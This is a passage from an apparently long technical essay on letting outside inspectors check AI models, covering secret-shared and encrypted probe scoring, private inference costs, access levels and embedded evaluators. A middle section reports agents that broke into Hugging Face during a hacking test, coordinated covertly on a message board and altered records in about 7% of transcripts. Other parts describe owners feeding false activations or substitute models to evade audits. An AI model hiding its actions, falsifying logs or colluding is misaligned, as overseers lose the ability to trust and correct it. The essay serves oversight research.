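The owner's best strategy is to alter 10% of the servers, which succeeds just under 4% of the time. If the experts recognise only half of the altered machines they examine, the owner's best chance rises to about 8%. Detecting changes inside a modern chip is difficult and may destroy the chip, so the inspection could use up nine expensive servers to make one trustworthy. The inspection also covers only tampering that happened before the selection, so the tenth server has to go straight into the guarded room to keep the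 host from altering it on the way.

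## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared weights

Cryptography can hide the inspector's tests from the owner and the owner's weights from the inspector, without either side trusting a chip. The two sides compute on encrypted or secret-shared numbers and reveal only the agreed result. This takes little compute for a single probe but is very slow for a whole language model. In either case, the owner can still enter false numbers.

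### Why both sides want secrecy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the problem a simple definition. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

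$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

Activations belong in the first overlap. The tests can end up in the other, because an owner wants to be sure the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, and watching the evaluator is the easiest way to check.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tests private from the AI company. Their questions could end up in the next model's training data, and questions about national security can be dangerous in themselves. The company could also game the tests, a risk Bucknall and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system being tested.

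Evaluators who use the owner's interface have to trust the owner not to keep their questions. For this reason, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues write that most proposals for secure audits protect only the owner. ZkAudit, for example, assumes that the owner sees the whole audit.

Keeping the tests secret from a model's owner can make an audit worse. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an owner can provide more access and information without seeing the tests. They concede that evaluators may then spend time rediscovering things the owner already knew.

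### A probe score from secret shares

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The owner holds $h = (3, 5)$, the inspector holds the probe $w = (2, -1)$, and they want to calculate

$$w \cdot h = 2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 5 = 1$$

without showing each other their vectors. Protocols for this are called secure multiparty computation (MPC).

The arithmetic here keeps only the last two digits, so 103 counts as 3 and −1 counts as 99. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers. To share the 3, the owner picks 41 at random, sends it to the inspector and keeps 62, because 62 + 41 = 103. The inspector learns nothing about the 3 from the 41. The inspector splits the 2 in the same way.

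To add two shared numbers, each side just adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides use a triple, which consists of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits it into shares, so neither side knows $a$, $b$ or $c$.

| | Owner's share | Inspector's share | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 62 | 41 | 3 |
| $w_1$ | 35 | 67 | 2 |
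| $a$ | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| $b$ | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| $c$ | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Each side subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $h_1$ and announces the result. The owner announces 44 and the inspector 29, so both learn that $d = h_1 - a = 73$. They do the same with $w_1$ and $b$ and learn that $e = w_1 - b = 90$. This is safe because the random $a$ and $b$ disguise the 3 and the 2. The product they want is

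$$h_1 w_1 = (d + a)(e + b) = de + d\,b + e\,a + c.$$

Both sides know $d$ and $e$ and have shares of everything else, so each can work out a share of the product. Only the owner adds $de$:

$$\text{owner: } 73 \times 90 + 73 \times 50 + 90 \times 18 + 25 = 11{,}865 \rightarrow 65$$

$$\text{inspector: } 73 \times 62 + 90 \times 12 + 35 = 5{,}641 \rightarrow 41$$

The shares add up to 106, which counts as 6, or 3 × 2. With a fresh triple, the same steps turn 5 × (−1) into shares such as 7 and 88, which add up to 95, which counts as −5. The owner's total is then 65 + 7 = 72, and the inspector's is 41 + 88 = 129, which counts as 29. The owner sends 72 to the inspector, who adds 29 and gets 101, which counts as 1.

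The two sides must never use a triple twice. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out that if the same random number disguises two secrets, subtracting one disguised value from the other gives the difference between the secrets. A neutral dealer can make triples quickly, but a dealer who tells the inspector $a$ gives away $h_1$, because $h_1 = d + a = 3$. The owner and inspector can make triples together instead, which takes longer.

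Only the inspector should learn the score. If the owner also saw it, the owner could enter $h = (1, 0)$ and see 2, the first number in the probe. Even an owner who enters only real activations could solve for a probe of 4,096 numbers from 4,096 scores. The inspector can likewise learn the first number in the activations by entering $w = (1, 0)$, so the owner has to limit how many scores it gives out.

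### The same score with homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) needs fewer messages. The inspector encrypts 2 and −1 with its own key and sends them to the owner, who can multiply an encrypted number by a known one and add encrypted numbers together without decrypting anything:

$$3 \cdot \text{Enc}(2) + 5 \cdot \text{Enc}(-1) = \text{Enc}(1)$$

The owner returns the encrypted result and the inspector decrypts it. The owner should mix fresh randomness into the result before sending it, because the noise in it can otherwise reveal something about the 3 and the 5.

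Most HE work on language models uses CKKS, a scheme that packs a long vector into one ciphertext and allows small errors. In *Cachemir*'s (2026) set-up, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers. Going by the scheme's published settings, it can take up about 29 megabytes, roughly 440 times the size of the same numbers unencrypted at two bytes each.

*TurboFHE* (2026) explains that each multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext, so only a certain number are possible in a row. The owner then has to refresh the ciphertext with an operation called bootstrapping. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that bootstrapping is slow and adds error of its own. A probe never needs more than one multiplication in a row, so it doesn't require bootstrapping and can use much smaller ciphertexts.

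### Why a whole transformer costs so much more

The two sides could run the entire model under either method. With secret sharing, the inspector would hold a random-looking share of every weight, which is useless without the owner's share. With homomorphic encryption, the owner would keep the weights and the inspector would send encrypted text.

But a transformer does more than add and multiply. Softmax needs exponentials and division, and the rescaling in each layer needs a square root. With secret shares, even checking whether a number is negative takes several messages, because you can't tell the sign from either share, 62 or 41, alone.

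With HE, the usual solution is to replace each curve with a polynomial. For example,

$$e^x \approx 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6}$$

gives 2.67 at $x = 1$, close to the true 2.72, but at $x = 5$ it gives 39 instead of 148. A longer polynomial is more accurate but needs more multiplications, and so more bootstrapping. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) avoids polynomials by looking the values up in a table while they stay encrypted.

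Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and say that cryptography turns the usual costs upside down. Matrix multiplication takes most of the time in an ordinary run, and the nonlinear steps take most of it in a private one. Their picture comes from the small BERT models that most of these systems use. The timings for Llama 3 8B in *MOAI* (2026), an HE system, look quite different:

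| Step in one layer | GPU seconds per token |
|---|---|
| Attention, including softmax | 1.57 |
| Other multiplications by weight matrices | 18.33 |
| Bootstrapping, three times | 3.36 |
| The feed-forward part's curve (SiLU) | 0.82 |

Matrix multiplications take about three quarters of the time here, probably because the matrices are much larger than BERT's. At the sizes an inspector cares about, speeding up the nonlinear functions alone won't make homomorphic encryption fast.

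### How fast private inference is now

*MOAI*'s steps take a total of 24.1 seconds per layer. For 32 layers, plus 2.5 seconds to choose the output token, that comes to about 13 minutes of GPU time per token. This is an average over a batch, so a single token processed alone could take longer. The input was also only one token long, so attention required almost no computation.

MPC is faster. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, with the first private run of a 7-billion-parameter model, at about five minutes per token. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues timed a newer two-party system, SIGMA, on Llama 2 7B. SIGMA took 22 seconds to produce one token from a 131-token prompt, and 38 minutes to produce 100 tokens. Ma and colleagues report that FuseFSS is 1.24 to 1.5 times faster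 than SIGMA on BERT and GPT-style models, though by default it treats the weights as public.

| System | Model | Time per token | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (MPC) | LLaMA 7B | about 5 minutes | three parties follow the protocol and don't collude |
| SIGMA (MPC) | Llama 2 7B | about 22 seconds | two parties follow the protocol and don't collude |
| *MOAI* (HE) | Llama 3 8B | about 13 minutes of GPU time | the owner runs the calculation it was asked to run |

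SIGMA's time is for two machines on a fast local network. Pal and colleagues also give 22.2 seconds for a slow network with a 60-millisecond delay, only 0.1 seconds more. That can't include all the network delay, because SIGMA's two parties have to exchange messages in every layer, and one exchange in each of 32 layers would already add 1.9 seconds. The slow-network time probably counts the delay only for the extra messages in Pal and colleagues' own checks.

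The amount of data is a serious problem for larger models. Das and colleagues project that running a 70-billion-parameter model privately would take minutes to hours of computing per token, gigabytes of data transfer, and terabytes of communication for setup. The largest model in their main comparison has 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024.

They also found that published speeds are nearly impossible to compare. Of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, only one had matching assumptions, and that was because one team had rebuilt the other's system. Seven of the 62 systems run the model exactly. The rest approximate or modify it, so an inspector would have to check that the private version still behaves like the declared model.

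Fifty-five of the 62 assume that the participants are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. Rival states can't assume this about each other. The assumption that the parties don't collude is much easier to accept if the two parties are the owner and the inspector, since neither wants to help the other read its secrets.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a system called MOSAIC that reaches 72 billion parameters but needs a trusted GPU. That GPU disguises the large multiplications and sends them to untrusted GPUs without revealing the text or the model to them. The trusted GPU's own work takes only 43 milliseconds per token. With this method, a small machine guarded by both states could use the owner's computing cluster, but both states would still have to trust that machine, and MOSAIC doesn't check the cluster's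 results. If they trust the hardware, an enclave is simpler, and Pal and colleagues put its slowdown at 5% to 10% for language models.

### Keeping only the probe private

An audit of 3,000 conversations with 500 generated tokens each would take about 37 years on one GPU at MOAI's speed. Reading activations from existing texts is much faster, because each text needs only one pass. At 22 seconds a pass, SIGMA could process 3,000 short texts in about 18 hours, plus any preparation that the measured time leaves out.

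The plan that needs the least computation is for the owner to run the model normally and use cryptography only for the probe score, $w \cdot h$. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and the probe needs 4,096. MOAI multiplies an encrypted vector of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in 0.18 seconds. If the encrypted vector is the probe and the activations from 4,096 texts replace the weight matrix, the same multiplication produces 4,096 scores. Scoring 10,000 texts should therefore take about half a second of GPU time. With secret sharing, the owner would have to send a disguised version of all 41 million activation values from those texts, about 330 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

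| | What the owner sees | What the inspector sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model private | the length of each text | the agreed output | seconds to minutes per token |
| Only the probe private | the texts and the layer | the scores | about a second for 10,000 texts |
| Inspector downloads activations | the texts and the layer | the activations | no cryptography |

Even if the probe is private, the owner can get a good idea of its purpose from the questions, for example if five hundred of them are about hacking. The owner could also still run the weakened model B on those questions. If the inspector downloads the activations instead, the probe stays just as hidden, and the inspector can check the activations for consistency. A private probe is better only if the owner refuses to release raw activations.

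The inspector can train a probe this way too. The inspector compares each score with a secret label, encrypts the errors and sends them to the owner. The owner multiplies each activation by its encrypted error and returns the encrypted sum, which the inspector decrypts and uses to adjust $w$. Each round gives the inspector one vector of 4,096 numbers, so 100 rounds reveal about as much as 100 activations.

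A secret edit is much harder. The edited vector would reveal the edit, so it must be hidden from the model's owner, and every later layer has to run privately. For an edit at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, this takes about half as much work as running the whole model privately.

### Private inputs can still be false

Suppose a probe score above 0 means that the model is lying. With the real activation $(3, 5)$, the score is 1. The owner instead enters $(1, 4)$, taken from a harmless text, and the protocol correctly calculates

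$$2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 4 = -2.$$

MPC and HE keep the inputs secret but don't verify that they are true, so the inspector sees no sign when one is false. Four of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed protect against "malicious" participants who break the protocol's rules, but even these can't stop someone from following the rules but entering a false number.

To rule this out, the owner has to commit to the weights in advance, prove that they produce $h$ from the inspector's text, and prove that the private calculation used the same $h$. The last step adds little overhead to the ordinary zero-knowledge proof of the model's run. As with any such proof, the committed weights could still belong to B.

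If the text is encrypted as well, the owner has to prove it did a calculation correctly on numbers it can't read. Merbaum and colleagues say that proofs and HE can each take orders of magnitude more computation than the original run, so using both on a whole model would be extremely slow. But hiding the text, as in an enclave, does stop the owner from using model B only for the hacking questions.

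### Pal and colleagues' hidden test tokens

Pal and colleagues give users a way to check which model a company is running, which works only because the company can't read the prompt. The user hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and blocks attention between them and the real text, so the tokens don't affect the answer. The company runs the model on the disguised prompt and returns the scores for every position. The user then compares the test tokens' scores with a list that a trusted party made earlier with the genuine model.

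In honest runs on different batch sizes, the differences between the returned scores and the listed ones added up to at most 11. The total was at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning and at least 3,499 with 8-bit weights. A threshold of 15 to 20 would therefore catch a fine-tuned copy like B, provided the list came from A.

With MPC, however, the company can still tell which position is which. It could falsify only the last one, which is often the one that matters. In a prompt of 100 tokens plus three test tokens, this would go undetected about 97% of the time.

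To cover the other positions, Pal and colleagues add one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens. A small network is trained to identify the pattern from the model's final hidden states. A company that skips a position has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. The network is right about 99% of the time, but their rule rejects the run if the network is wrong at any position. If the errors were independent, an honest run of 100 tokens would pass only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. They didn't test whether the noise check detects a close copy of the model.

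With SIGMA, the method is reportedly about 15 times faster than zkLLM, taking 22 seconds against 370 for one token and 2,260 seconds against 35,860 for 100 tokens. But the 100-token figure for zkLLM is for proving each new token separately. Proving the finished answer in one pass should take far less time than SIGMA needs to generate it. Unlike zkLLM, SIGMA also hides the prompt from the company.

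All of this assumes public weights. If the weights are secret, only the company can make the list of correct scores, and it would have to prove that the list came from the committed weights, which looks feasible. The company can safely know the whole list, because it can't see which entry the user picked. A list of 1,000 three-token entries gives it a 0.1% chance of guessing the right one, and at zkLLM's speed the proofs would take about 20 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. The private run would have to use the same rounding as the proof, or even correctly computed scores would miss the threshold.

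The noise check is harder to preserve. The user needs the lookup table to add the noise to the starting vectors, and $W_U$ to convert the final hidden states into scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, those two matrices contain about an eighth of all the weights. Someone trustworthy also has to train the noise networks on the real model.

### Gupta, Katz and Miers' two servers

In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), a client splits its query between two servers that may cheat but don't work together. The client checks the answer using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Gupta and colleagues report that this is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and that a client can use Llama 2 70B with 179 megabytes of storage instead of 140 gigabytes.

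Their method doesn't suit a model whose weights must stay secret, because the owner would have to give the weights to a second server that it doesn't control. According to Merbaum and colleagues, the check also depends on a trusted party that prepares it and doesn't collude with the server running the model. In a remote inspection, the owner would be both the trusted party and the server's operator, so it could prepare a check that its own false answers would pass.

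Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, needs only one server and no trusted preparation. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the client checks each product with a faster version of Freivalds' method and does the rest of the computation. With it, a laptop can run the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens a second if the client doesn't need to hide the prompt. But anyone can check the preparation only because the matrices are public. The client also sees each matrix's inputs and outputs, which are enough to copy a secret model's weights.

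## What developers have let outside evaluators see

When outside researchers investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they went to the company's offices and read the records OpenAI gave them. They had neither encrypted computation nor a remote interface to the model's activations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders much deeper access, but mostly on site.

### Six days at OpenAI

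In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), sets out the terms of the investigation.

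The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

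About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the outside researchers couldn't prompt. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The outside researchers did get GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind the other 5%, with its cybersecurity filters turned off, and a "rail-free" version. They used Sol mainly to read transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They were therefore relying on a model involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled them.

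METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they can't see what was removed.

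METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident. They add that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents".

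### Finding the missing transcripts

The researchers found a large gap in their evidence. For the first two visits, they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They also had a copy of the message board where the agents secretly talked to one another. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them.

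Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. (One miss in 100 is still compatible with nearly 5% of the activity being missing.)

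This check needed two separate records of the same events. A remote inspector with both records could also have done it. It works well against a poor selection of evidence, but an owner who deleted a transcript together with all its messages would pass. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but relied on OpenAI's word that it hadn't.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had altered the evidence to make it look as though it ran one command when it ran another. These alterations were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that an inspector can receive false records from an honest owner if the model can access the software that keeps the records.

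### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 have confusingly similar names for their levels. Charnock and colleagues grade what a company gives evaluators, from AL1 to AL3:

- AL1 is black-box access for at least 20 business days. It includes versions of the model without refusals, the model's raw reasoning and the ability to turn off safety classifiers.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model picks its words.
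- AL3 adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, for more than 20 days.

The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for such access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. They class looking at activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2, so an evaluator who wants to run a probe needs AL3.

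Brundage and colleagues' proposed levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, instead describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Access to models | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus token scores, for a few weeks or months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box, for months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
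| AAL-3 | White-box, for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, including weights and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

An evaluator with AL3 access could still have weak assurance, because the activations could come from model B while the company hides model C. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for missing a model like C. They propose AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China. It would include unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and taking apart samples of the hardware.

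The OpenAI investigation didn't meet even AL1, since it lasted six days and gave no access to the main model. But it went further than ordinary testing in other ways, as the investigators read unredacted reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Brundage and colleagues borrow two practices for protecting secrets from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated place, physical or digital, for studying sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An inspector's clean team could examine raw activations in a clean room and report only its conclusions. This arrangement works between companies because a court can punish anyone who leaks, but it would be much harder to enforce against a rival state's inspectors once they had gone home.

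Brundage and colleagues also want the room to keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. At OpenAI, by contrast, the researchers began their draft on the premises, and OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts after they left.

### Documented grants of deeper access

As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed private arrangements. Their examples of more-than-basic access are modest:

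- Companies had offered fine-tuning on custom data, but the example they cite was open to the public through the company's own interface.
- Companies had also let outsiders see token probabilities and change some sampling settings.
- OpenAI and Anthropic had given government AI institutes in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety classifiers, with details such as the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses.

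The third grant helps evaluators find ways past a safeguard, but it doesn't show what the model itself computes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic itself ran the steering experiments on that model, described earlier. Google DeepMind's enclave test in August 2026 covered only prompts and answers.

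At least one later agreement does cover a model's internals. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work includes an analysis of model internals, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). How much that analysis can establish will depend on whether Goodfire runs its own experiments or receives results from experiments run by OpenAI's staff.

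### Embedded evaluators

Before these agreements, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). These evaluators would have roughly the same access to training, testing and staff as employees. Later that month, the large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

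Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo says such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the group lists four claims a developer should be able to make about a model that might work against it:

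1. Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A remote interface to activations could help an evaluator check the second and fourth claims. To check the first and third, the evaluator needs training records and logs of internal use, which experiments on the finished model cannot replace.

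Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out the promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get employee-level access.

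The METR team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. His worry seems fair, since in the OpenAI investigation three people had to leave most of the reading to a model they didn't fully trust.

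Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

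Evaluators inside a company also depend on staff feeling free to talk to them. A few weeks after the pledges, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

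### A desk in the building or a remote interface

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two arrangements also protect different secrets and catch different kinds of cheating.

| | Evaluator beside the staff | Remote interface |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's secrets | Evaluator may see plans, training methods and security details | Owner can limit what leaves, byte by byte |
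| The inspector's tests | Owner can see them if the evaluator uses its computers | Owner can see the requests unless an enclave or cryptography hides them |
| Independence | Daily contact, and often an invitation the owner can withdraw | Less contact, but the owner can still cut off access |
| False activations | Hard to notice on a screen the owner controls | Inspector can test whether the numbers fit together |
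| An undeclared model | Staff, logs and computing records may reveal it | Nothing in the results will reveal it |

An owner can cap a remote inspector's downloads at one gigabyte but has no way to limit what an embedded evaluator remembers. One sentence about a training method could be worth more to a competitor than a gigabyte of activations, so a rival state might find it easier to accept a remote interface than a foreign inspector on site.

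An evaluator who asks a company's server for the activation vector after layer 16 gets whatever the server sends, so working in the company's building doesn't make the vector more reliable. But an evaluator in the building can ask an engineer which weights file the server loaded and look for other files.

The two approaches would work better together. An embedded evaluator could watch the owner load the weights onto a server, check their hash against an earlier commitment and search the computing records for model C. An outside team could then send its experiments to that server and test the results for consistency. The evaluator would still have to trust the tool that displays the hash, but a dishonest owner would have to fool both the evaluator and the outside team.

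### Why developers hold back

Companies refuse access mainly to protect trade secrets and privacy. Training data and logs can contain personal information, and Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can extract some training data even through an ordinary interface. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may forbid a company from showing certain information to foreign nationals. The government would have to change or waive those rules before another state's inspectors could see that information.

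Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that a standard set of terms would save negotiation, and that one employee could be the contact for all evaluators. To reduce the security risks, they suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator access only to what the task requires. These measures are common in other industries and should be enough for a trusted auditor, but they offer much less protection against an inspector with a government's resources.

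Anthropic says it doesn't publish some of its safety information because it could help attackers, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It instead shows this material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

OpenAI's reason for withholding the research model seems stronger, because the model had just helped to attack another company. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. Running a model to see what else it would do carries some risk, but evaluators can study its activations without letting it act. OpenAI could have run passages from the saved transcripts through the model, without giving it tools or generating new text, and returned the activations or a probe's scores. OpenAI would have had to decrypt the model, but the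 model would have had no way to send a command.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disputes. An evaluator invited by the company can do this only if the company has agreed to let it publish the refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.
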